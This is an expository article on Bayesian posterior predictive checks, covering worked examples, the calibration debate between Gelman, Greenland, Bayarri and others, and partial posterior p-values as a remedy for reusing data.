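# Posterior predictive checks and the auditing of probabilistic models by their predictions

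## What a posterior predictive check is

A posterior predictive check is a Bayesian method for judging whether a fitted model is compatible with the data it is supposed to describe. The analyst uses the model to simulate many datasets, each the same size as the real one, and looks at whether the real dataset would stand out among them. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the user guide for the widely used Bayesian modelling program Stan, compares this to a lineup in which the model has a problem if the real dataset is easy to pick out. The check works only with what the model produces, so someone who did not help build the model can run it.

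### From a prior to a prediction

A probabilistic model describes how data arise, with chance included. Most such models contain unknown numbers, which statisticians call parameters. Take these twenty yes-or-no observations, an example from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*:

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

A simple model treats each observation as a toss of a possibly biased coin. Every toss has the same chance θ (theta) of coming up one, and no toss affects any other. The model's only parameter is θ, which is unknown.

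Bayesian analysis describes this ignorance with a probability distribution. The *prior* is the distribution over θ before the data come in. The prior here is uniform, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for a given value of θ. The sequence has seven ones and thirteen zeros, and the tosses are independent, so the likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³. This sequence is about two and a half times as probable at a rate of 0.35 as at 0.5, and nearly 14,000 times as probable as at 0.8.

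Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution over θ given the data. Here it is Beta(8, 14), from the Beta family, a standard set of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The two parameters are the counts of ones and zeros, each plus one. The posterior mean is 8/22, or about 0.36, and roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 0.26 and 0.46.

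The posterior is a statement about θ, though, and nobody can observe θ. To compare the model with data, the analyst has to turn it into a statement about data. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*:

p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

Here y is the real dataset, yʳᵉᵖ is a possible new one, and the vertical bar means "given". For each value θ could take, the formula weights the probability of the new dataset if that value were true by how plausible the value is in light of the real data. It then adds up the results.

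A dataset drawn from this distribution is called *replicated data*. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe it as the data that would appear if someone repeated today's experiment tomorrow, with the same model and the same unknown θ. A replicate is a whole dataset (twenty observations, in the example), which the lecture slides *BDA lecture 8a* distinguish from a prediction of the single next observation. The analyst also has to decide what stays fixed across replicates. The sample size usually does, but if the experimenter had planned to stop at the thirteenth zero, the replicates should stop there too, and their lengths would vary.

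Averaging over θ in the integral combines two kinds of uncertainty that Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling* separates: uncertainty about θ, because the data are limited, and variation in new data, which would remain even if θ were known exactly. A shortcut is to simulate from a single best estimate of θ, which is how *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes predictive checking in frequentist statistics, where parameters are not assigned probabilities. The difference is noticeable in small samples. With θ fixed at 0.35, the number of ones in twenty tosses has a standard deviation of about 2.1. Averaging over the posterior raises it to 2.9. Simulations from the shortcut vary too little, so an ordinary dataset may look unusual beside them.

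### The procedure

In practice analysts rarely solve the integral. They simulate from it:

1. Draw a value of the parameters from the posterior.
2. Simulate a complete dataset using that value.
3. Compute the *discrepancy*, a number that summarises some feature of a dataset, such as its average, its largest value or its share of zeros.
4. Repeat many times, then see where the discrepancy of the real dataset falls among the simulated ones.

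Some discrepancies also depend on the parameters, which changes the third step slightly. The check needs little extra computing. Gelman and colleagues point out that Bayesian software usually produces draws from the posterior anyway, and that the same replicates can be used for as many discrepancies as the analyst wants to try.

The usual one-number summary is the *posterior predictive p-value*. It is the share of replicated datasets whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of the real data. A value near one half means that the real data sit in the middle of the simulations, while a value near 0 or 1 is a bad sign because it means they lie at an edge. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, interprets the number literally, as the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data. It is often misread as the probability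 that the model is correct.

Gelman, Meng and Stern treat the p-value as a convenience from a time when plotting the simulations was laborious. They prefer to plot the real value against the simulated ones. Unlike the p-value, the plot shows the size of a misfit in the units of the data. In a very large dataset, an error too small to matter can produce a p-value of zero.

### Twenty observations, checked twice

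The first discrepancy is the number of ones. The real sequence has seven, and the replicates average 7.3. About 59% of replicates have seven or more, so the p-value is 0.59 and the check does not indicate a problem.

That result was almost guaranteed, because the analyst estimated θ by counting ones. The replicates will therefore contain about as many ones as the data, whatever else is wrong with the model. The p-value would still have been between 0.5 and 0.7 if the sequence had contained any other number of ones from two to twenty.

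The check can also use the order of the observations, which are two ones, five zeros, five ones and eight zeros. The value switches only three times. Under the model, two neighbouring observations differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.44 over the posterior. There are nineteen neighbouring pairs, so a replicate has about 8.4 switches on average. About 98% of replicates have three or more, so the p-value is 0.98. Fewer than 3% have three or fewer.

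So the ones and zeros come in clumps, and the assumption that no toss affects another looks doubtful. How doubtful is a matter of judgment, since about one in 35 replicates is this extreme, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. An analyst who decided to count switches only after noticing the clumps should discount the result further.

The same dataset passes one check and comes close to failing another because a check can reveal only the kind of failure that its discrepancy measures. Predictive Science Lab's course page *Posterior Predictive Checking* demonstrates this with two sequences of fifty coin tosses. A computer generated one at random, and the instructor made up the other by hand, trying to imitate a fair coin. Both sequences pass a check on the number of heads, with p-values of 0.46 each. The random sequence also passes a check on the number of switches (26 switches, p-value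 0.22), but the invented one fails because it has 36 switches and none of 1,000 replicates had more. The instructor switched too often, which is the reverse of the fault in the twenty observations.

Choosing a good discrepancy therefore requires thinking about the model. The Stan guide gives an example that fits a Poisson distribution to counts with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The Poisson is a standard model for counts in which the variance must equal the mean, so an average of 5 implies a standard deviation of about 2.2. The check on the average gives a p-value of 0.49, but the check on the standard deviation gives zero, because no replicate was as spread out as the real data. The analyst also learns from this check that the model's spread needs repair. The standard deviation would be a poor choice for a normal distribution, because that model has a separate parameter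 for spread and will nearly always match it. The guide generally recommends choosing a quantity that does more than re-measure a parameter the analyst has already fitted.

In *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, Ladislas Nalborczyk adapts the textbook example of counting switches to ninety appointment slots for a psychology study. Participants turned up for 55 of them, and the record had 28 switches between presence and absence. Replicates averaged 42 switches, and only 71 out of 10,000 had 28 or fewer. Nalborczyk attributes the difference to the time of day, because more people missed appointments early in the morning, around lunch and late in the afternoon, a pattern that a model with a single attendance rate cannot reproduce.

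A recent study of strategic behaviour, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), similarly pairs an overall rate with a switch rate, and adds the average payoff. The researchers simulated 2,000 datasets for each group. Instead of using p-values, they counted a quantity as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the real one. This criterion tests whether the model is close enough to be useful, whereas a p-value measures how surprising the real data would be under the model.

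### What the reviewer needs, and what stays out of sight

Suppose now that the person running the check is an outside reviewer. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, break any predictive check down into its ingredients, and the reviewer's shopping list follows directly:

- the real data
- simulated datasets from the fitted model, or a way to generate them
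- a discrepancy to compare them on

The modeller could supply the simulations as a plain file of a few thousand datasets. The reviewer can choose the discrepancy after receiving the file, which makes it harder for the modeller to prepare for a particular test.

Quite a lot stays out of sight:

- the sampler, meaning the algorithm that draws parameter values from the posterior
- the code that implements the model and the simulations
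- the reasoning that led the modeller to this model and not another

The reviewer may not need the model's equations. The modeller may supply only finished simulations, but if they also share saved posterior draws and a routine that simulates data from them, the reviewer can produce new predictions without repeating the fit.

The drawback of this convenience is that a check can fail because of the model or because of *inference*, the computation that turns a model and data into a posterior and predictions. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the check does not distinguish between inaccurate inference and a model that cannot generate the data. Suppose, in the example with twenty observations, that a programmer swaps the two parameters of the posterior and draws θ from Beta(14, 8). The replicates now average 12.7 ones,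 and the p-value for the number of ones rises from 0.59 to 0.98. To two decimals, this equals the p-value for the number of switches when the code was correct and the independence assumption was at fault, so a reviewer with only the p-value could not tell which error had occurred.

According to the Predictive Science Lab page, an analyst may reject a model that does badly on predictive checks but cannot accept a model because it does well. A model that passes might still fail a check that uses a different discrepancy. The reviewer is also trusting that the simulations came from the model.

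### Power and calibration

How much a pass or a failure should count depends on two properties of the check. The first is *power*, the probability that the check rejects a wrong model. Power depends on how the model is wrong. When the data are clumped, a check on the number of ones has almost no power, while a check on the number of switches has much more. Power also depends on the amount of data, which is small here at twenty observations.

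The other property is calibration. A check is *calibrated* if its p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is correct. A reviewer who rejects whenever the p-value is below 0.05 then knows that they will reject a correct model 5% of the time. Without calibration, the p-value is hard to interpret. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives the example of a p-value of 0.4. This value is unremarkable if a correct model's p-values are spread evenly, but it could be a warning if they bunch tightly around 0.5.

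Posterior predictive p-values are not calibrated in general, because the analyst fits and checks the model on the same observations. In an extreme case, when the test statistic is the number of ones in binary data, the p-value stays close to 0.5 whatever the data. Statisticians disagree about how much this affects the value of the check. A newer question is whether reviewers could check an AI system's theories the same way, by testing the predictions without examining the reasoning behind them.

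## The case for checking a model against the data it was fitted to

Statisticians who defend posterior predictive checks accept that a correct model's p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. They do not mind because they use the checks to learn how a fitted model fails to reproduce the data, not to reject wrong models at a fixed rate. For that purpose, the data used to fit the model are the natural comparison.

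### Why the posterior became the reference

Irwin Guttman introduced posterior predictive assessment in 1967, according to Gelman and colleagues. George Box took a different route in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which splits a model into a predictive part for criticism and a posterior part for estimation. Box compared the data with the *prior predictive distribution*, the distribution of datasets that the model implies before anyone fits it:

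p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, held that analysts should draw conclusions from the posterior only after this check has failed to discredit the model. Box (1982) reasoned that Bayesian inference "completely solves the problem of estimation" and can help to rank rival models, but takes its models as given. In his view, criticism therefore needs a frequentist justification, based on how often a correct model would produce data like those observed.

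In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Donald Rubin (1984) argued that frequency calculations belong in an applied Bayesian's tool-kit and formally defined the posterior predictive check. Rubin's replications are conditional on both the model and the observed data, whereas Box's, as the lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* point out, are conditional on the model alone.

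The difference is largest when the prior is vague. Gelman and colleagues take 100 observations with a mean of 5.1 and a largest absolute value of 8.1, and ask whether 8.1 is suspiciously large. The model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1. To express near-total ignorance, they give θ a uniform prior from −100,000 to 100,000.

After fitting, θ is very probably within 0.2 of 5.1. In the posterior check, 149 of 1,000 replicates had a maximum above 8.1, so the p-value is 0.15 and the largest observation is unremarkable. In the prior check, each replicate gets a new θ, typically in the tens of thousands, and fewer than one in 10,000 has a maximum as small as 8.1. The model fails the prior check badly because the prior was a poor guess, not because of outliers. With 100 observations, however, the prior has practically no influence on the estimate of θ.

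Gelman and colleagues conclude that the posterior check treats the prior as "an outmoded first guess", while Box's prior check treats it as a real population from which nature draws values of θ. Some Bayesians use *improper* priors, whose total probability is infinite. These make the prior check impossible, because there is no distribution to simulate from.

### Discrepancies that depend on the parameters

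Rubin's discrepancy was a number computed from the dataset alone. The 1996 paper let it depend on the parameters too. The main example is the chi-squared discrepancy:

X²(y; θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − E(yᵢ | θ))² / Var(yᵢ | θ)

For each observation, the analyst squares the difference between its value and its expected value under the model, then divides by its variance under the model. If the model is right and θ is known, each term averages one, so the total for *n* observations should be about *n*.

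But θ is not known. The classical solution is to compute X² at the best-fitting θ and lower the expected total by one for every parameter fitted. For some models, though, nobody can say how many parameters to count. Gelman met this problem when reconstructing brain images from gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. X² came to about 30,000, which was clearly too high. If an improved model had given 22,000, its fit would have been much harder to judge, because it is unclear how many parameters to count for a continuous image whose brightness cannot be negative.

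The Bayesian version does not need that number. For each posterior draw of θ, the analyst computes X² twice, once for the real data and once for a dataset simulated with the same θ. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated data have the larger X².

Letting the test quantity depend on the parameters makes the check more lenient. Gelman and colleagues consider a linear model with 250 observations and 200 fitted parameters, whose X² at the best fit is 80. The classical reference distribution has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the fit is three standard deviations worse than expected, with a p-value of about 0.005. The parameter-dependent check in effect compares 80 with a distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 30, which gives a p-value of about 0.16.

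Defenders of the milder verdict argue that an excess of 30 is large relative to 50 but small relative to 250 observations, and may not harm the conclusions. A critic would call the milder verdict a loss of power. Which description is fairer depends on the purpose of the check.

### Whether the data are used twice

Gelman (2007) argues that the p-value needs no adjustment, because analysts can read it literally as a statement about future data. He makes this argument in a comment on M. J. Bayarri and M. E. Castellanos's paper *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, and the comment has the same title.

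Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, points out that if the models were correct and one could observe replications in many settings, the new value would exceed the observed one in 40% of the cases with a p-value of 0.4. In that sense the p-value is a calibrated forecast, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For a check to be calibrated, its p-values must instead be uniform under a correct model.

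Gelman calls a number that meets this second requirement a *u-value*. A number can be both a p-value and a u-value if the data determine the parameters very precisely, or if the distribution of the discrepancy does not depend on the parameters. Otherwise the analyst generally has to choose between the two. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) favors the u-value, because p-values with very different distributions are hard to interpret and compare between models.

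The phrase "using the data twice" came up again in 2014, when Gelman published an email exchange with the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. Gelman argued that the p-value uses the data exactly once because it is a conditional probability given the data. Greenland pointed to the formula, Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) > T(y) | y), where T is the discrepancy. The data y appear to the right of the vertical bar, where they are used to build the predictive distribution, and to the left, where they set the point at which the tail begins. Gelman answered that by this standard y² also uses the data twice.

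Greenland is right about the arithmetic, but it does not settle much. He thought that double use makes recalibration necessary but does not discredit a method, and Gelman did not want a recalibrated number. Gelman (2016) gives a more useful answer, that the supposed double use "represents a dimension of the data that is virtually automatically fit by the model". The number of ones in the coin example is such a dimension. The model does reproduce it, so a pass is accurate, but we learn little from it.

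### An observation of 500

Gelman illustrates the choice between the two numbers with a single observation, y, from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the discrepancy is y.

Suppose that y turns out to be 500, five standard deviations from what the prior led the analyst to expect.

1. The prior is so much vaguer than the observation that the posterior nearly ignores it. The posterior mean is 499.95 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1.
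2. A replicate has the same mean. Its standard deviation is about 1.41, because it combines the uncertainty about θ with the variation in new data.
3. The real value is 0.05 above that mean, or 0.035 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.486.

The p-value would fall to 0.025 only if y exceeded 28,000. The u-value, which gives y's position in the prior predictive distribution, is 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Gelman prefers the p-value here. The estimate of θ is good, and the prior did not distort it. The u-value depends heavily on the prior standard deviation, which has almost no effect on the conclusions. With a standard deviation of 50, the u-value would have been below 10⁻²², and with 5,000 it would have been 0.46. The posterior is practically the same in both cases, and the p-value only moves from 0.44 to 0.50.

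Greenland drew the opposite conclusion. An observation of 500 is direct evidence that something has gone badly wrong, perhaps because someone recorded the data in the wrong units or made them up. Greenland would want to know about that before combining the observation with any prior, and the posterior check does not reveal it. The posterior is fine only if the model for the data is correct, and neither of them believed that it generally is.

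Gelman replied that the harm from a weak prior depends on what the analyst is predicting. In a model of many groups, such as patients in different hospitals, a weak prior does little harm to predictions for hospitals that already have plenty of data, but it can ruin predictions for a new hospital that has none. He thought analysts should replicate whatever they intend to predict, so some would keep the parameters fixed and others would redraw them. Greenland proposed that analysts always report a prior check or a recalibrated p-value alongside the raw p-value. Gelman thought it a good idea to look at several kinds of replication but would not make it a rule, partly because an analyst with a flat prior cannot run the prior check. Greenland saw "no convergence between us here", and said in a last message that they agreed on the broad principle but not the details.

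Gelman is right on the narrow question of whether the prior distorted the estimate. But Greenland's worry matters more to an outside reviewer, who has less reason than the analyst to trust the data. Posterior replicates would not expose a mistyped observation of 500, so the reviewer would also have to ask for simulations from the prior, which are usually easy to produce.

Gelman's second example counts against the posterior check. An analyst plans 1,000 observations but has only ten, and fills in the other 990 by simulating from the fitted model. The discrepancy is the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the completed dataset. Since 99% of that dataset comes from the model, the p-value stays near 0.5 even if the ten real observations are plainly lopsided. Gelman concedes that a u-value would work better here and, considerably more cautious than in 1996, recommends avoiding discrepancies that depend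 on unknown quantities unless they contain very little imputed information.

### Finding out how a model fails

The most common complaint about posterior checks is that they rarely reject a model. Gelman (2010) replies that rejection was never the goal, because all the models he works with are false and he could reject any of them with enough data.

A check can also formally reject a model for a misfit too small to matter in practice. In an analysis of elections that Gelman describes, 12.6% of the seats changed party, while in 95% of the replicated datasets, between 13.0% and 14.3% did. The model clearly fails to reproduce this feature of the data, but it is off by only about one percentage point.

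Gelman and Shalizi (2010) develop this attitude into a philosophy in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They connect model checking with Karl Popper's falsificationism, the view that scientists learn by deducing predictions from a theory and looking for observations that contradict them. The aim of checking is "to learn how, in particular, this model fails", so that the next model can be better.

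Their main example is a study of legislative redistricting by Gelman and Gary King. The first model assumed that redrawing a state's districts shifts partisan bias by a constant amount, in favour of one party or the other. Gelman and King then plotted the bias after each election against the bias before it. The old bias strongly predicted the new one where the districts had not been redrawn, but predicted it much more weakly where they had. The main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party it had favoured. A model with a constant effect could not have shown this, and Gelman and King found it without having a rival model in mind.

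That graph compared the data with fitted lines and used no simulated datasets. Gelman and colleagues give an example that does use them, based on an insurer's records of deaths between the ages of 35 and 64. Their model assumed that the death rate rises with age, and rises faster as people get older. The chi-squared check gave a borderline p-value of 0.063. A plot of nine simulated datasets was more informative, showing that the simulated death rates at the oldest ages were mostly higher than the real ones. The likely explanation is that the insurer had turned away older people in poor health.

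Many Bayesians would compare models by their posterior probabilities instead. Gelman and Shalizi object that these probabilities cover only the models on the analyst's list. If the true model is not on the list, updating favors the closest candidates and gives no warning if they too are poor. A predictive check can give grounds for rejecting a model even when there is no alternative. The 1996 paper compares this to a customer refusing a defective product even though it is the only one available.

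Gelman says he has no interest in power, yet he and Shalizi accept the philosopher Deborah Mayo's point that passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the relevant way. This is very close to a demand for power. An analyst who uses checks only to find faults can do without power, since a fault is informative whenever it turns up, but a reviewer who wants to rely on a pass needs it.

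### Making the rival model explicit

The psychologist John Kruschke agrees that analysts should compare simulated data with real data, but disagrees that they should then compute a p-value. In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013), he argues that an analyst who notices a misfit should add a term for it to the model, fit the larger model, and check whether the term is credibly different from zero.

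Kruschke generated fifty data points from a gentle curve with some extreme outliers, and fitted a straight line with normally distributed errors. The curvature was visible in a plot. He measured it by adding up how far the two end points lay above the line and subtracting the same quantity for the two middle points. The check gave a p-value of 0.116, which most analysts would treat as a pass. A larger model, which included a curved term and allowed for outliers, estimated the curvature at 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

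Kruschke then tried to discredit this larger model, which was the correct one. He searched its plot for any odd pattern, found what looked like a twist among the outliers, and wrote a discrepancy measure to capture it, which gave a p-value of 0.032.

The first result mostly shows the risk of using a weak discrepancy. The discrepancy used four points out of fifty, and the outliers had inflated the spread of the simulations, so a better choice might have detected the curve. The second result is harder to answer. Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust for the number of discrepancies tried, since each only describes another aspect of fit. That is reasonable for an analyst looking for improvements, but a reviewer who chooses the discrepancy after seeing the data could use the same freedom to fail a correct model. Kruschke's remedy lets others examine the reviewer's suspicion, but it takes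 more work, because the reviewer has to know the model well enough to extend it and then fit the extended model.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, grant that Kruschke may be right that the comparison of model with data could itself be Bayesian. They imagine an artificial intelligence that does the whole analysis. It could fit models and perhaps expand them, but they cannot say how it would judge a discrepancy without a "homunculus", a little observer inside to look at the graphs. They also have no rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to act on, and do not know how much repeated checking and revision changes the statistical properties of the final model.

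*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) addresses part of this gap. It describes tests on quantities that are independent and uniformly distributed whenever the model is correct, so a pattern among them helps locate the fault. The resulting p-values are uniform for datasets of any size, apart from errors in computing the posterior. An analyst who revises a model several times can divide a fixed error rate among the successive tests. But the tests need posterior draws of these quantities, so a reviewer who has only the simulated datasets cannot run them.

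## The case that reusing the data weakens the check

Critics of posterior predictive checks worry most that a badly wrong model can pass them. Fitting a model pulls its simulations towards the data, which can make the p-value unremarkable. M. J. Bayarri, James Berger and M. E. Castellanos made this argument mainly through worked examples, and James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valerie Ventura quantified the effect with theorems.

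### A check that always gives one half

Take *n* observations from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean θ. The prior on θ is flat, and the discrepancy is the sample mean ȳ. The p-value then follows in two lines:

θ | y ~ N(ȳ, σ²/n), so ȳʳᵉᵖ | y ~ N(ȳ, 2σ²/n)

Pr(ȳʳᵉᵖ ≥ ȳ | y) = 1/2

The posterior is centred on the observed mean, so the replicated means are too, and half of them exceed it whatever the data are. Gelman defends this result by arguing that the model can match any sample mean, so it should pass.

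That defence is weaker when the model includes a definite assumption that the data contradict. In *Lecture 9*, Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012) consider a normal model with a mean of exactly zero and an unknown variance, and measure discrepancy by the distance of the sample mean from zero. If four observations all lie close to 1,000, the mean is obviously not zero. But the model can fit these values only with an enormous variance, which makes a sample mean of 1,000 not very surprising. With four observations, the posterior predictive p-value never falls below about 0.12, however far from zero they lie. An ordinary t-test would reject the model, because it measures the spread of the observations around their own mean.

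Outliers can have the same effect. The lecture takes ten observations from a standard normal distribution, changes the smallest to −8, and fits a normal model with unknown mean and variance. The check on the smallest observation gives a p-value of 0.133. The outlier raises the estimated standard deviation from about 1.1 to 2.6, so −8 is only 2.7 estimated standard deviations below the mean.

### How the p-value depends on the discrepancy

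Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, derived the general pattern for large samples and approximately normal discrepancies. Let r be the correlation between the discrepancy and the parameter estimates across datasets from a correct model. The posterior predictive p-value then behaves like this:

p ≈ 1 − Φ(Q), where Q ~ N(0, τ²) and τ² = (1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

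Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If τ is 1, the p-value is uniform and the check is calibrated. As τ shrinks, the p-value bunches around one half.

The numerator measures how much the real discrepancy varies around the fitted model's prediction. It is small when r is large because the fit has already accounted for most of the variation. The denominator measures how much the replicates vary around the same prediction, and it is large because uncertainty about the parameters adds to the ordinary variation in new data. The real value therefore tends to fall too near the middle of a distribution that is too wide. For the sample mean, r is 1 and τ is 0, so the p-value is always one half.

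A *plug-in* check simulates from a single best estimate of the parameters. This leaves out the uncertainty about them, so its τ² is 1 − r², which is closer to 1. The formulas give the following rates for checks that reject when p is 0.05 or less. The power columns assume a departure from the model that a calibrated check on the same discrepancy would detect 80% of the time.

| Correlation r | Posterior check: rejects a correct model | Posterior check: power | Plug-in check: rejects a correct model | Plug-in check: power |
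|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 64% | 2.9% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 37% | 1.1% | 57% |
| 0.9 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.008% | 10% |

Statisticians call a check *conservative* if it rejects correct models less often than the stated rate. Such a check can also miss wrong models. At a correlation of 0.9, the posterior check detects the wrong model only once in 200 tries.

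The correlation also affects how to read a p-value someone else has reported. A p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable when r is 0, but when r is 0.9 it is about as surprising as a calibrated p-value of 0.02. Robins and colleagues compare this to hearing that the temperature is 30 degrees without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Analysts rarely report the correlation, and most readers could not use it to convert the p-value to a calibrated one.

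Discrepancies that depend on the parameters have the same problem, as a textbook check of Simon Newcomb's data shows. In 1882 Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light took to travel a fixed distance. *Bayesian Data Analysis* fits a normal distribution to them and checks whether the middle of the data is lopsided by comparing how far the 6th and 61st smallest values lie from the unknown mean. The book reports a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations and concludes that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues reran the check with a million simulations and got 0.208. They objected that nobody can tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing how such p-values are distributed. Under the large-sample formula, it corresponds to a calibrated p-value of about 0.05, which makes the asymmetry much harder to dismiss as chance.

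Plots, which Gelman prefers to p-values, have the same problem. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Rejoinder*, point out that the plotted replicates come from the same posterior predictive distribution as the p-values, and that this distribution is in the wrong place when the fit has been pulled towards the data. They add that passing such a check "does very little to instill confidence" in a model.

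### How often a correct model can fail

Posterior predictive p-values are usually conservative, but not always. Meng (1994), in *Posterior Predictive p-Values*, proved a limit on false alarms. If the model is correct, then

Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ 2α

An analyst who rejects at 0.05 will therefore reject a correct model at most 10% of the time. This bound applies to the average rate when each dataset is simulated using a new θ drawn from the prior, so the rate could be higher for particular values of θ. The bound does not apply to improper priors, because nobody can draw θ from them.

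The proof starts with q(θ), the ordinary p-value that the analyst could compute if θ were known. It is uniform when the model is correct. The posterior predictive p-value is the average of q(θ) over the posterior. Suppose that this average is at or below α in a share *h* of datasets. Then q averages at most α across those datasets. Because q is uniform, any share *h* of its values must average at least *h*/2, which is the average of the smallest ones. So *h*/2 is at most α, and *h* is at most 2α.

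Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2018), in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, describe exactly which distributions a posterior predictive p-value can have. One random variable is below another in the *convex order* if the expected value of every convex function of it is no larger. Roughly, it has the same mean but is less spread out. Posterior predictive p-values are always below the uniform distribution in this order, because averaging reduces spread. The paper also proves the converse, that any distribution below the uniform is the distribution of some posterior predictive p-value. Some of these distributions reach Meng's bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

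In one of the paper's examples, a particle moves along a track. With α set to 0.05, the track runs straight for 0.9 units and then enters a loop 0.1 units long. The particle travels a random distance, uniform between 0 and 1, and goes round the loop clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. An observer sees where it stops but not which way it went. The discrepancy is the distance travelled.

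1. The particle stops on the loop 10% of the time. Call its clockwise distance from the entrance *d*.
2. If it went clockwise, the chance that a new particle would go at least as far is 0.1 − *d*. If it went anticlockwise, the chance is *d*.
3. Both directions are equally likely, so the p-value is the average of the two, which is 0.05 wherever on the loop the particle stopped.

A correct model therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less 10% of the time, twice the nominal rate. This happens because which positions are extreme depends on the direction, and we cannot tell from the data which direction is right. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson met the problem in computer security, where a monitor looks for connections that use a network port unusual for the application that made them, but often cannot identify the application.

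They still think posterior predictive p-values are very conservative for everyday models, and expect exceptions mainly in complex ones. An analyst who wants a guarantee against false alarms can double the p-value. This doesn't guarantee against missed faults, because the p-values can cluster arbitrarily close to one half, and doubling them makes faults even harder to detect.

### Taking the discrepancy out of the posterior

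Bayarri and Berger proposed to fit the model only to the information that the discrepancy does not contain. If t is the observed value of the discrepancy T, the *partial posterior* is

p(θ | y without t) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(t | θ)

The analyst divides the likelihood by the probability density of t, which removes the information t carries about θ. Replicates simulated using the resulting posterior give the *partial posterior predictive p-value*. For the related *conditional predictive p-value*, the analyst estimates θ from what remains in the data once t is known, then predicts T given that estimate. Robins and colleagues proved that both p-values are calibrated in large samples, under some technical conditions.

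In the example with a mean of zero and an unknown variance, both methods give the ordinary t-test. For the ten observations with an outlier at −8, the partial p-value is 0.0016, compared with 0.133 for the posterior check.

The repair does not help when the discrepancy does not measure how well the model fits. In the coin example with seven ones in twenty tosses, the number of ones contains all the information in the data about θ. Removing it leaves only the prior, and the partial p-value is 14/21, or 0.67. Eighteen ones would have given 0.14, but only because a uniform prior makes all 21 possible counts equally likely and three of them are 18 or more. Neither p-value measures whether the tosses depend on one another. For the sample mean with a flat prior, the partial posterior is the flat prior, so there is no p-value, which is arguably less misleading than a p-value of one half.

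The main difficulty is computational, because the analyst needs the density of the discrepancy for each value of θ, and this density often has no formula. The usual shortcut of starting from ordinary posterior draws works badly when the model and data clash, because the partial posterior may then be far from the ordinary one. Each new discrepancy also needs its own partial posterior, so a reviewer cannot try several discrepancies on a single file of replicated datasets.

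### The comparison on grouped data

The 2007 paper by Bayarri and Castellanos compares the methods on hierarchical models, which describe data in groups and treat the true group means as draws from a common distribution. It tests whether a check would detect that the common distribution is not normal. The discrepancy is the largest group average, a choice suggested in *Bayesian Data Analysis* itself.

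One simulated dataset had five groups of eight observations. Four of the true group means came from a normal distribution centred on 1, and the fifth came from one centred on 5. The group averages were 1.56, 0.64, 1.98, 0.01 and 6.96. The partial p-value was 0.01, but the posterior predictive p-value was 0.41, too high to suggest a problem with the model.

The paper then simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three non-normal distributions of the group means, with either five or ten groups of eight observations. The table gives the share of datasets with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

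| True distribution of group means | Groups | Partial | Posterior | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exponential | 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gumbel (skewed, long right tail) | 5 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gumbel (skewed, long right tail) | 10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Log-normal | 5 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Log-normal | 10 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The partial check missed the fault more than half the time, as expected with so few groups, but the posterior check almost never detected it. When the model was correct, the partial p-values were nearly uniform with as few as five groups, while the posterior p-values were still far from uniform with 200.

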